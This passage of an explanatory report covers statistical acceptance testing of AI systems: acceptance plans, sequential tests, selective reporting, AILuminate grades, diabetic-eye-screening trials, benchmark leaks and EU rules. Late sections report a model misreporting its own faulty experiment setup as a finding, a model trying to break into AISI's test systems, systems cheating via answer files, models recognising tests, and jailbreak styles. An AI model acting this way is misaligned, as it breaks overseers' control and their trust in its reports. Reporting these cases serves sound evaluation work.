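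| 95% upper confidence limit below 0.8% | 9 | 46% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The first rule is called simple acceptance or shared risk, because the supplier and the customer share the consequences of wrong decisions. Near the limit, the decision is little better than chance. OIML notes that the two sides therefore usually agree on a maximum margin of error as well. One rule for checking measuring instruments limits the margin to a third of the permitted error. Meeting a similar condition for a 1% failure rate would take about 3,600 trials.

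The second rule makes the supplier bear the uncertainty, because its system has to do clearly better than 1% to be likely to pass. In OIML's terms, the gap between the 1% tolerance limit and the highest passing result, 0.6%, is already a guard band. The guide cites ISO 14253-1, an engineering standard whose default guard band is two standard errors wide, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3%.

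The third rule adds a margin for problems that the confidence limit does not cover, such as a grader that misses some failures, so the supplier bears that doubt too. The 0.8% in the table is only an illustration, and a standard should base the margin on evidence about the problem it is meant to cover. If the tester has already corrected the result for grader error, adding a margin for the same error would count it twice.

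A guard band can also protect the supplier. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard error is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. A regulator who wants to ban an AI system already in use might reasonably need similar proof that it exceeds the permitted failure rate. With 2,000 trials and 95% confidence, the regulator would need to find at least 29 failures. Customers would bear the risk that a system with fewer failures still exceeds the permitted rate.

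### Choosing an acceptance plan

An acceptance plan sets the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. For a failure rate limit of 1%, the smallest plan that keeps false acceptance to about 5% is 299 trials with no failures allowed. However, this plan rejects many good systems. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing.

A plan with 773 trials and three failures allowed has the same 5% chance of passing a system that fails 1% of the time, but a 93% chance of passing one that fails 0.2% of the time. A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. The table shows points on the curves for three plans.

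| True failure rate | 299 trials, no failures allowed | 773 trials, 3 allowed | 2,000 trials, 12 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% | almost 0% |

A perfect test would pass every system with a failure rate below 1% and reject all others, so its curve would drop straight down at the limit. Adding trials makes a real curve steeper. Changing only the number of failures allowed moves the curve sideways, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. With 773 trials and no failures allowed, the chance of accepting a system with a 1% failure rate would fall to 0.04%, but the system with a 0.2% failure rate would pass only 21% of the time.

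The choice of plan depends on what the two errors cost:

average cost = (share of bad systems × chance they pass × cost of false acceptance) + (share of good systems × chance they are rejected × cost of false rejection)

Suppose half the systems that suppliers submit fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 0.2% of the time. If accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one each cost £100,000, allowing three failures in 773 trials minimises the average cost of errors. If a false acceptance costs £1 million and a false rejection still costs £100,000, the best limit is two failures, and errors cost about £18,400 per system on average. Under the plan with 299 trials they would cost about £47,300, so the extra 474 trials are worthwhile if each costs less than about £60. The calculation has to include harm to people who neither buy nor sell the system, or it will favour a plan that is too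 lenient.

The 5% is the chance that a system failing 1% of the time gets a certificate. The chance that a certified system is bad also depends on what suppliers submit. If half the submitted systems are bad, about 8% of those that pass the 299-trial plan will be bad. If nine in ten are bad, 45% of those that pass will be. OIML similarly notes that wrong decisions about a factory's products are more common when many of them are close to the limit.

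### Retesting and stopping early

A supplier can defeat these rules without falsifying any data, most simply by repeating the test. A system with a 5% chance of passing any one attempt has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and a 40% chance in ten. If the supplier publishes only the successful attempt, the report will be accurate but misleading.

A standard can require suppliers to register every attempt before it starts and to report them all. It can also allow a fixed number of attempts and divide the 5% equally among them. For three attempts, each would need 408 trials without a failure instead of 299. A supplier who has repaired the system should be able to try again, but with new test items.

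Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the tester checks the result after 299, 473, 628 and 773 trials, and stops as soon as the upper confidence limit is below 1%. Each check would be a valid test on its own, but a system that fails 1% of the time has an 11% chance of passing at least one of them. With no limit on the number of checks, such a system would eventually pass.

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial. Abraham Wald developed the basic method for inspecting military supplies during the Second World War. In one version, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at a failure rate of 0.2% than at 1%. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, and each failure divides it by five. The system passes if the ratio reaches 20.

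For a system that fails 1% of the time, the ratio averages 1 however long the test runs. It can therefore reach 20 in at most one test in 20, since reaching it more often would push the average above 1. Systems that fail more often are even less likely to reach 20. The chance of false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the tester checks the results or decides to stop.

A system with no failures passes this test after 373 trials, and each failure adds about 200 trials. A system that fails 0.2% of the time needs about 620 trials on average, fewer than the 773 in the fixed plan. The standard still has to set a maximum number of trials and specify what happens to a system that reaches it without passing.

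### Choosing what to report

Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time in each of ten languages, and the supplier runs 299 trials in each. There is a 40% chance that at least one language will have no failures. The supplier could then advertise a certificate for that language alone. Similarly, a supplier could choose the maximum allowed failure rate after seeing the results. If the upper limit came out at 1.4%, it could claim to have been aiming for 1.5%.

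An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the online pharmacy's assistant fails on 0.3% of messages about orders, 3% of those about prescriptions and 20% of those about combining medicines. Given the shares of use above, its overall failure rate would be 0.74%. It would meet a 1% limit even though a fifth of its answers about combining medicines were wrong.

The remedy is to set a separate limit for each important group and each severe kind of failure. A system that must pass in every group is no more likely to pass overall than in its worst group, so the chance of false acceptance stays at 5% or less. However, good systems will be rejected more often. A system that fails 0.2% of the time in each of ten groups has a 93% chance of passing the 773-trial plan in any one group, but only a 48% chance of passing in all ten. A standard should therefore set separate limits only for groups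 where a failure would matter, and require enough trials in each.

Preregistration prevents most of these tricks. Before the first trial, the tester gives someone else a dated plan that fixes:

- the system version and the target population
- the limit, the confidence level and the decision rule
- the number of trials, or the stopping rule
- the groups that have their own limits
- the treatment of missing results
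- the number of attempts allowed

### Allowing an inconclusive result

With 2,000 trials, 12 or fewer failures show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, and 29 or more show that it is above. A count from 13 to 28 shows neither. A standard can include "inconclusive" as a third outcome for these counts, because calling them fails treats weak evidence as proof of a bad system. A system that fails 0.5% of the time would get an inconclusive result about one time in five.

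The third outcome needs a consequence, or suppliers will present it as a near pass. The simplest consequence is to withhold the certificate until the supplier runs a further test, under a rule that accounts for the earlier results.

A test can also be inconclusive because part of the system produced too little data. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault detector on a simulated system with 24 components under three levels of demand. They decided in advance how much data a component needed, and left 18 of the 72 combinations of component and demand unscored because they had too little. In the 20 components they could score, the detector never reported a lasting fault when there was none, so the upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% they had set beforehand.

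That result does not cover the other four components. The 20% limit is also lenient, as meeting a 10% limit would have required 29 components without a false alarm. Zhu and Chang gave separate verdicts on whether the test ran as planned, whether the detector met the limit and whether each of their hypotheses held. A single overall pass would have hidden the gaps in the data.

### AILuminate's safety grades

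MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots on how often they give harmful responses. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the overall grade as a way to help non-technical users make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and a group of language models labels each response as breaking the rules or not.

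| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference is based on the worse score of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If small models improve, the same grade will require a safer system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a competitive level of safety in one answer and as the minimum acceptable level in another. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems from 2024 or earlier, of which 12 were rated Good or Very Good and none Excellent.

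The grades use simple acceptance, because they depend on the observed share of bad responses. A system can give up to 12 bad responses to 12,000 prompts and still get an overall grade of Excellent. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get this grade 58% of the time. The sample is large enough for a stricter rule that requires the upper confidence limit to be below 0.1%. Six or fewer bad responses would meet that rule, if the prompts were independent and the grader made no mistakes.

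The same scale applies to each hazard, but 1,000 prompts are too few to prove that a system's rate is 0.1% or lower. Even with no bad responses, the upper confidence limit would be 0.3%. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the maximum for Excellent, would still get that grade for the hazard 41% of the time.

The other grades are uncertain too. Suppose a system gives five bad responses for one hazard and the reference gives ten. The ratio is 0.5, which is graded Very Good. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.13 to 1.6, so the true grade could be Very Good, Good or Fair.

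Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty. They designed the grader to miss few harmful responses, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. If it flagged only 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe system would have about 120 of its 12,000 responses flagged, ten times the number allowed for Excellent. MLCommons states that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. Using many prompts limits the effect of random mistakes, but not of consistent ones such as these false flags.

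Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on relative grades is much smaller, because the same grader marks the reference. But false flags move the ratio closer to 1. Suppose the grader catches every harmful response and also flags 5% of harmless ones. A system with a true rate of 1% and a reference with 4% would have observed rates of about 6% and 8.8%. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.68, lowering the grade from Very Good to Good. A system with a true rate of 13% would move up from Poor to Fair.

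According to the paper, a system's error band can span several grades. A report could therefore give a range, such as "Good to Very Good". For a grade of Excellent, people could check every flagged response and a sample of the others.

MLCommons has better protection against tuning. It keeps the official prompts secret and may exclude developers who use techniques that raise the score without making the system safer. But developers can prepare with an online practice test that uses the same private grader as the official test. The practice prompts are different, but a developer could still learn which harmful responses the grader tends to miss.

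### Two tests for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for it in photographs taken at ordinary doctors' offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of 900 participants that provided the evidence. The system had to do well on both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it detects, and specificity, the share of people without it that it clears.

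Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the formal test was whether the results ruled out 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity.

| | Result and 95% interval | Formal threshold | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 75%: lower limit clears it | 85%: lower limit does not |
| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 77.5%: lower limit clears it | 82.5%: lower limit clears it |

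The trial gives strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. It measured sensitivity in 198 people with the disease. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people with the disease to have an 85% chance of proving that sensitivity exceeds 85%.

The trial had good safeguards against the tricks described above. An outside company locked the system before the trial and kept the results from the developer until the end. Nobody analysed the data early. The experts who judged the photographs did not know the AI's answers.

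Missing results did not change the formal verdict either. Forty participants had no complete expert grading. When the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. The AI rejected the photographs of another 33 participants as too poor to use, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases, without the other assumption, would give a sensitivity of 83%.

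FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* requires a summary of clinical performance with confidence intervals, which lets readers check such claims for themselves.

A later system, AEYE-DS, had a stricter rule. Its lower confidence limits had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' summary of the FDA file. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports lower limits of 83.3% and 88.2% in the main study. In two smaller studies with a handheld camera, sensitivity was almost the same, at 92% and 93%, but the lower limits were 79% and 80%, so neither would have met the 82% requirement.

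The main study's results were for one photograph of each eye. With two photographs, the lower limit for specificity was 85.2%. The file recorded the requirement as not met and included an argument that the shortfall "does not involve any risks". Whether or not that is right, a standard should state before the test what happens if a system meets one requirement and narrowly misses another.

### How strict the proof should be

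The main argument for strict proof is that the supplier controls both the system and the amount of testing, while other people suffer most of the harm if the system fails. Strict proof counts doubt against the supplier, which gives a supplier with a good system a reason to run a larger test. Under simple acceptance, a supplier with a poor system can benefit from running a small test. If the observed failure rate only has to be below 1%, a system that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing with 100 trials and almost no chance with 2,000.

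One objection to requiring strict proof is that it costs a small developer as much as a large one. If experts charge £20 to mark each answer, 773 trials cost about £15,500, and the developer may have to pay again for every new version. Strict rules also reject some good systems, which does harm if the alternative is worse. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists using a standard examination detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies did not compare the specialists directly with IDx-DR, and the company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial. Still, a rule requiring proof of more than 85% sensitivity would have rejected a system that was probably better than many of the examinations patients were getting.

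This is a better reason to set a realistic limit than to accept weak proof. A standard can base the limit on how much harm is tolerable and how well the alternatives perform, and then require the confidence limit to meet it. For minor failures, such as a badly formatted answer, simple acceptance with a cap on the margin of error is probably enough.

Developers can also make strict proof cheaper by sharing the cost of test items and trained graders. Sequential tests need fewer trials when a system is much better than required. A standard could also offer a provisional certificate for limited use. For example, after 299 trials without a failure, a supplier might be allowed to handle 10,000 requests while testing continues. If the true failure rate were just under 1%, customers would see about 100 failures, which might be acceptable for wrong delivery dates but not for dangerous medical advice.

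## Whether the result holds in real use

Suppose the online pharmacy tests its assistant on 20,000 random messages from last year's log and finds 220 failures. The failure rate is 1.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.96% to 1.25%. The pharmacy then adds a button labelled "Ask about your medicines", customers start sending different messages, and the failure rate rises to 3%. The tester calculated the interval correctly, but it describes only last year's messages.

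### Why a limit does not carry over

Kaur argues that a test that finds no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in a different population of inputs. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of message and never on any other. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 test messages, a test of 520 has a 95% chance of finding no failures, and the tester will then correctly report an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the same kind makes up a fifth of real messages, the system will fail 20% of the time in use. Because that kind could be even rarer in the test and more common in use, the test result alone can't rule out any failure rate in use.

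The tester therefore needs an assumption that links the two populations, such as that no kind of message is more than W times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most W times the rate in the test, because no kind of failure can be more than W times as common. If W is 3, the limit of 0.57% becomes 1.7%. The tester can check this assumption only for the kinds of message that somebody has thought to count.

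### When the mix of messages changes

Another possible assumption is that only the mix has changed, and that the assistant fails as often as before on each type of message. The pharmacy's new button might have this effect:

| Type of message | Failure rate | Share of use last year | Share of use with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Prescriptions | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| Combining medicines | 20% | 1% | 8% |
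| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.1%** | **3.05%** |

The tester can calculate the 3.05% from the old results by weighting each question type's failure rate by its new share. This works if the test included every type, the new shares are known and the failure rate within each type has stayed the same. The last condition is doubtful, because the button might attract customers who take five medicines at once. The assistant might then fail on 35% of questions about combinations, and the overall rate would be 4.25%. Splitting those questions by number of medicines would solve this, but only if the old test included enough questions from people who take five.

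Reweighting can also make the estimate less precise. In a test of 3,000 messages drawn in proportion to last year's use, only 30 would be about combinations. After reweighting to the new shares, the standard error of the overall rate would be 0.66 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if the tester had drawn 1,000 messages of each type. Oversampling a rare type therefore helps protect the estimate's precision when that type might become common.

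Rankings of AI models also depend on the mix of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to a company that wants a model to write code.

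### Safety benchmarks and ordinary queries

Kaur measured how similar test prompts are to real ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in each text, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.19 with one another on the two measures, but benchmark prompts and real queries scored only 0.057 and 0.055.

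These figures show that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, which is unsurprising because their designers wanted to imitate attacks. Kaur points out that the comparison cannot show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. The benchmarks could be very unlike ordinary queries and still resemble the messages of people who want dangerous help. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

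Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, but this does not fit well with another result in the same analysis. On two measures of distance between whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

Similarity between test questions and real messages is only indirect evidence about failure rates. Two questions about medicines may differ by one word and have very different answers, while a polite question and a rude one may be equally easy. To find out whether the failure rate differs in real use, a tester has to grade answers to a sample of real messages.

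### Tests that measure the wrong ability

A test can also use the wrong kind of task. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. Suppose a supplier reports that its assistant scored 95% on a multiple-choice exam for pharmacists. The exam names each medicine and offers four answers, whereas customers write about "the small white ones" and forget to mention what else they take. Adding exam questions would narrow the interval around the 95% without making the score more relevant to those customers.

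The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability before they choose a benchmark, and to measure its parts separately. Here, working out which medicines a customer means is a different skill from knowing which ones are dangerous to take together, so a single score would not show which skill was missing.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmark designers often fail to check whether arbitrary features of the format undermine construct validity, citing a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues.

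Testers can check whether benchmark scores predict results on real tasks, but they need many systems to do it well. With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.7 between the two has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The tasks were based on its employees' work and included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the outputs by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

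The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the criteria on the work tasks and Astra met 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, so all of their work would have needed correction.

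The index did not predict the gap, but with only 11 tasks the size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error for the average difference would be about 17 points. A measured gap of 17 points could then reflect a true difference of anywhere from almost zero to 34 points.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks and real work diverge partly because benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement.

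Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test difficult, but if Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

### Leaked test items

When a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then remember answers that it could not have worked out. If it has memorised a share c of the items and its accuracy on the rest is a, its expected score is:

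score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 76% if it has memorised 20% of the benchmark's items. A tester can check for memorisation by writing new items of the same kind and comparing the scores, but a six-point gap is hard to detect. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, the tester needs about 760 new ones for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

A gap could also mean that the new items are harder. To check, the tester can run both sets on a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If that model scores the same on both, a gap for the newer model is more likely to come from a leak. Similar scores on old and new items do not rule out every problem. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores.

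In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps test data away from developers (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply unpublished data and a task based on it, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE started with results from one model and three tests, which involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST wants it to grow to hundreds of tasks, datasets or fields.

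A hospital or manufacturer that supplies its own data could learn how several models perform on material close to its real work. This reduces both the mismatch between test and use and the risk of leaks. But participation is voluntary, and in the early phases NIST will choose data partly for how easy they are to add to the system, so the tasks will not be a representative sample of what people do with AI. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

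Hidden test items also become less reliable with use, because a developer who can submit many versions of a system and see each score can tune the system to the items without reading them. Limiting submissions and regularly adding new items both help.

### Sensitivity to wording

Benchmark questions are usually tidy, while customers make typing mistakes and phrase the same request in different ways. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

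| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Rewording by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases within each kind of change, so a typical typing mistake does less harm. Rewording may look harmless partly because a language model did it, which Romanou and colleagues suggest could have made the questions more uniform and easier for other models. The experiment also left out the newest models, which may be less sensitive to these changes.

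A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Some of those reversals were probably due to chance, because each model ran only once on each version and models with similar scores can easily swap places.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. For some models, differences between versions accounted for up to half of the variance. At half, a model that is 80% accurate overall would get one of two randomly chosen versions of a question right and the other wrong about 16% of the time. Part of the difference between versions comes from ordinary run-to-run variation, which the experiment could not separate from the effect of wording.

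A tester who draws real messages from the pharmacy's log has little need to add typing mistakes, because the sample already contains them in the right proportion. If staff wrote the items, the tester can collect several realistic wordings of each and pick one at random. This gives an unbiased estimate of average performance over the wordings without any extra runs. But a bad choice of instructions that apply to every item can lower all the results together, so the tester should use the instructions from the real product or try several sets.

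For harmful requests, the alternative wordings should include ones that attackers might use. Kaur notes that published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur also recommends reporting results for new types of attack separately from results for known ones.

### Too little effort to bring out ability

A score can be too low because the tester gave the model poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's models, according to EconoTimes (2026). A margin of error for sampling around the 62.7% score would not have shown that the same model could score so much higher.

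The more useful figure depends on the claim. The standard setup lets testers compare models under the same conditions, while the adapted setup gives a better idea of what the model can do. For a dangerous ability, the higher figure matters more, since a determined user will look for the setup that works best. For a customer service product, the tester should use the setup that customers will get.

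Reading failed runs often reveals that a score partly measures the setup. Refusals, answers in the wrong format and runs that hit a spending limit can all be signs of this. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models. With that setup, a model that was right in 90% of the runs that returned an answer would score only about 70% overall.

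The tester can raise the limits until the score stops improving and try several prompts, using items that are not in the final test. The International Network recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also warns that this tuning can fit the test too closely and make the AI look more capable than it is.

### Loopholes and recognised tests

Some systems get credit without doing the task, such as by opening a file that contains the answers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its tests. Its researchers checked the monitor against known examples of cheating. They treat the monitor's counts as a lower bound because it may miss some cases.

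In one cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an external service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak.

Testers can include impossible tasks. If a system "passes" three of 50, the tester has found at least one loophole, and the 95% interval for the rate of false passes on such tasks is about 2% to 16%. The rate may be lower on ordinary tasks, where the system can also pass by doing the task. After closing the loophole, the tester should rerun every system in the comparison, because the others may have used it too.

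Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### New versions and new users

A supplier may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The buyer should therefore record the exact version where possible and regularly rerun a fixed set of items to check for unannounced changes.

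Suppose the pharmacy keeps 300 messages for this purpose. After an update, the assistant fails on 18 that it used to handle correctly and succeeds on six that it used to get wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the update has probably made the assistant worse. This check gives an early warning but doesn't replace the full test, because 300 messages with no failures would be barely enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and developers may start tuning the assistant to messages they see every month.

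Users' questions can change even if the system does not. Customers who get good answers about deliveries may start asking about their symptoms. To detect this, the pharmacy can grade a random sample of real messages each month. Suppose the failure rate was 0.6% at release, and the pharmacy investigates whenever it finds six or more failures in 300 messages. The table shows how often it would investigate.

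| True failure rate | Chance of an investigation each month |
|---|---|
| 0.6%, as at release | 1% |
| 1.2% | 15% |
| 3% | 89% |

The rule usually catches a large increase within a month or two. If the failure rate only doubles, detection takes more than six months on average. Lowering the trigger to four failures would catch the smaller increase sooner but cause more false alarms. The pharmacy could instead grade more messages or add up the results over several months.

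Counting types of message takes less work than grading answers, because software can do it for the whole log. The counts would show a sudden rise in questions about combining medicines before anyone had graded an answer. They should include messages that fit no existing type, since these may be the first sign of a new use. Complaints can reveal specific faults, but they do not give a failure rate, because many customers never notice a wrong answer.

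### When to retest and when results expire

A standard can name the events that require a new test before anyone has a reason to avoid one. For the pharmacy, the rules might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, hidden instructions or tools | Run the fixed set at once, then the full test before renewing the certificate |
| Six or more failures in the monthly sample | Investigate, limit the affected use and retest |
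| A large change in the mix of messages | Reweight the old results; test new items if the limit is close or a type is new |
| A new language or group of customers | Test messages from that group before opening the service to them |
| Evidence that hidden items have leaked | Replace the items and retest |

These rules depend on somebody noticing the event, so an expiry date is useful in case nobody does. The date should depend on how quickly use might change. Suppose the upper confidence limit on the failure rate was 0.6% at release and the requirement is 1%. The pharmacy expects new kinds of message to grow by one percentage point of total use each month, and assumes the assistant fails on up to 10% of them. The possible failure rate then rises by about 0.09 points a month and reaches 1% after a little over four months. If monthly samples show that the new messages are easier than expected,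 the pharmacy can justify a later expiry date.

An old test result can stop being valid even when the software stays the same, because customers may use it differently. But expiry dates can also force suppliers to pay for tests of systems that have not changed. A fair compromise is to renew the certificate without a full test when the system is the same and the monthly samples are large enough to support the original claim. Ten monthly samples of 300 messages with no failures would support a limit of 0.1%, but only for the average over those ten months.

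### Secret or public test items

Keeping test items secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions, wrong answers or a poor match between the items and the claim they are meant to support. Published answer keys have contained many errors, as in the physics benchmarks discussed in the section on grading, and experts could correct those errors only because they could read the items.

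People cannot always check a published benchmark. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, marked one as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because there was too little information. Eight is too few to describe the whole field, but a standard could easily require suppliers to publish the information reviewers need.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test items under controlled access. However, the supplier can still record the items if the tester sends them to a model running on the supplier's own servers. The tester can run the model elsewhere, as NIST does, or have the supplier agree not to keep the items, which is harder to verify.

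Secret items with a public method are usually the better choice for a certificate. The public can see how the tester defined the population, drew the items and graded the answers, while independent reviewers inspect the items. After each round, the tester can publish a random tenth of the items and replace them. If the set has 1,000 items and outside experts find no faults in the 100 published, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the set is faulty, not counting faults they would not recognise. The tester should publish the remaining items when the set goes out of use, so others can check past results.

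## What current standards require and what a test report should contain

A supplier who wants to know how to test an AI system can look to EU law, formal standards and voluntary guidance. EU law is binding but does not specify how to measure performance, and most of the formal standards that could fill that gap were still drafts in early December 2026. The voluntary guidance offers more help with measurement.

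### EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The supplier's instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The rules would normally apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, but not to the shop's customer service assistant.

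Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or confidence level, and it does not require a margin of error. Under that article alone, a supplier could declare 95% accuracy after a test with 19 correct results out of 20, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%. Other articles make this harder. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, Article 9 requires suppliers to fix their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial change to the system. These are the beginnings of a sampling plan, a decision rule and a retesting rule, but the supplier still chooses the numbers.

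The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A lack of standards was one reason for the delay, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If a supplier follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has officially listed for this purpose), regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for these standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality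 management.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has not requested standards for these models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is right for the conditions of the test, has external validity if it holds in the real world, and is reproducible if someone else could repeat it. Sampling error and grader mistakes threaten internal validity, and a mismatch between test and use threatens external validity. But these three requirements do not specify how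 many items to test or what result is good enough.

### Formal standards

The main formal document on testing AI is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, published in November 2025. It requires testers to use the processes and documentation of an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Testers list what could go wrong, rank each risk by likelihood and severity, and choose tests accordingly. An online pharmacy would therefore test advice about combining medicines more thoroughly than delivery dates.

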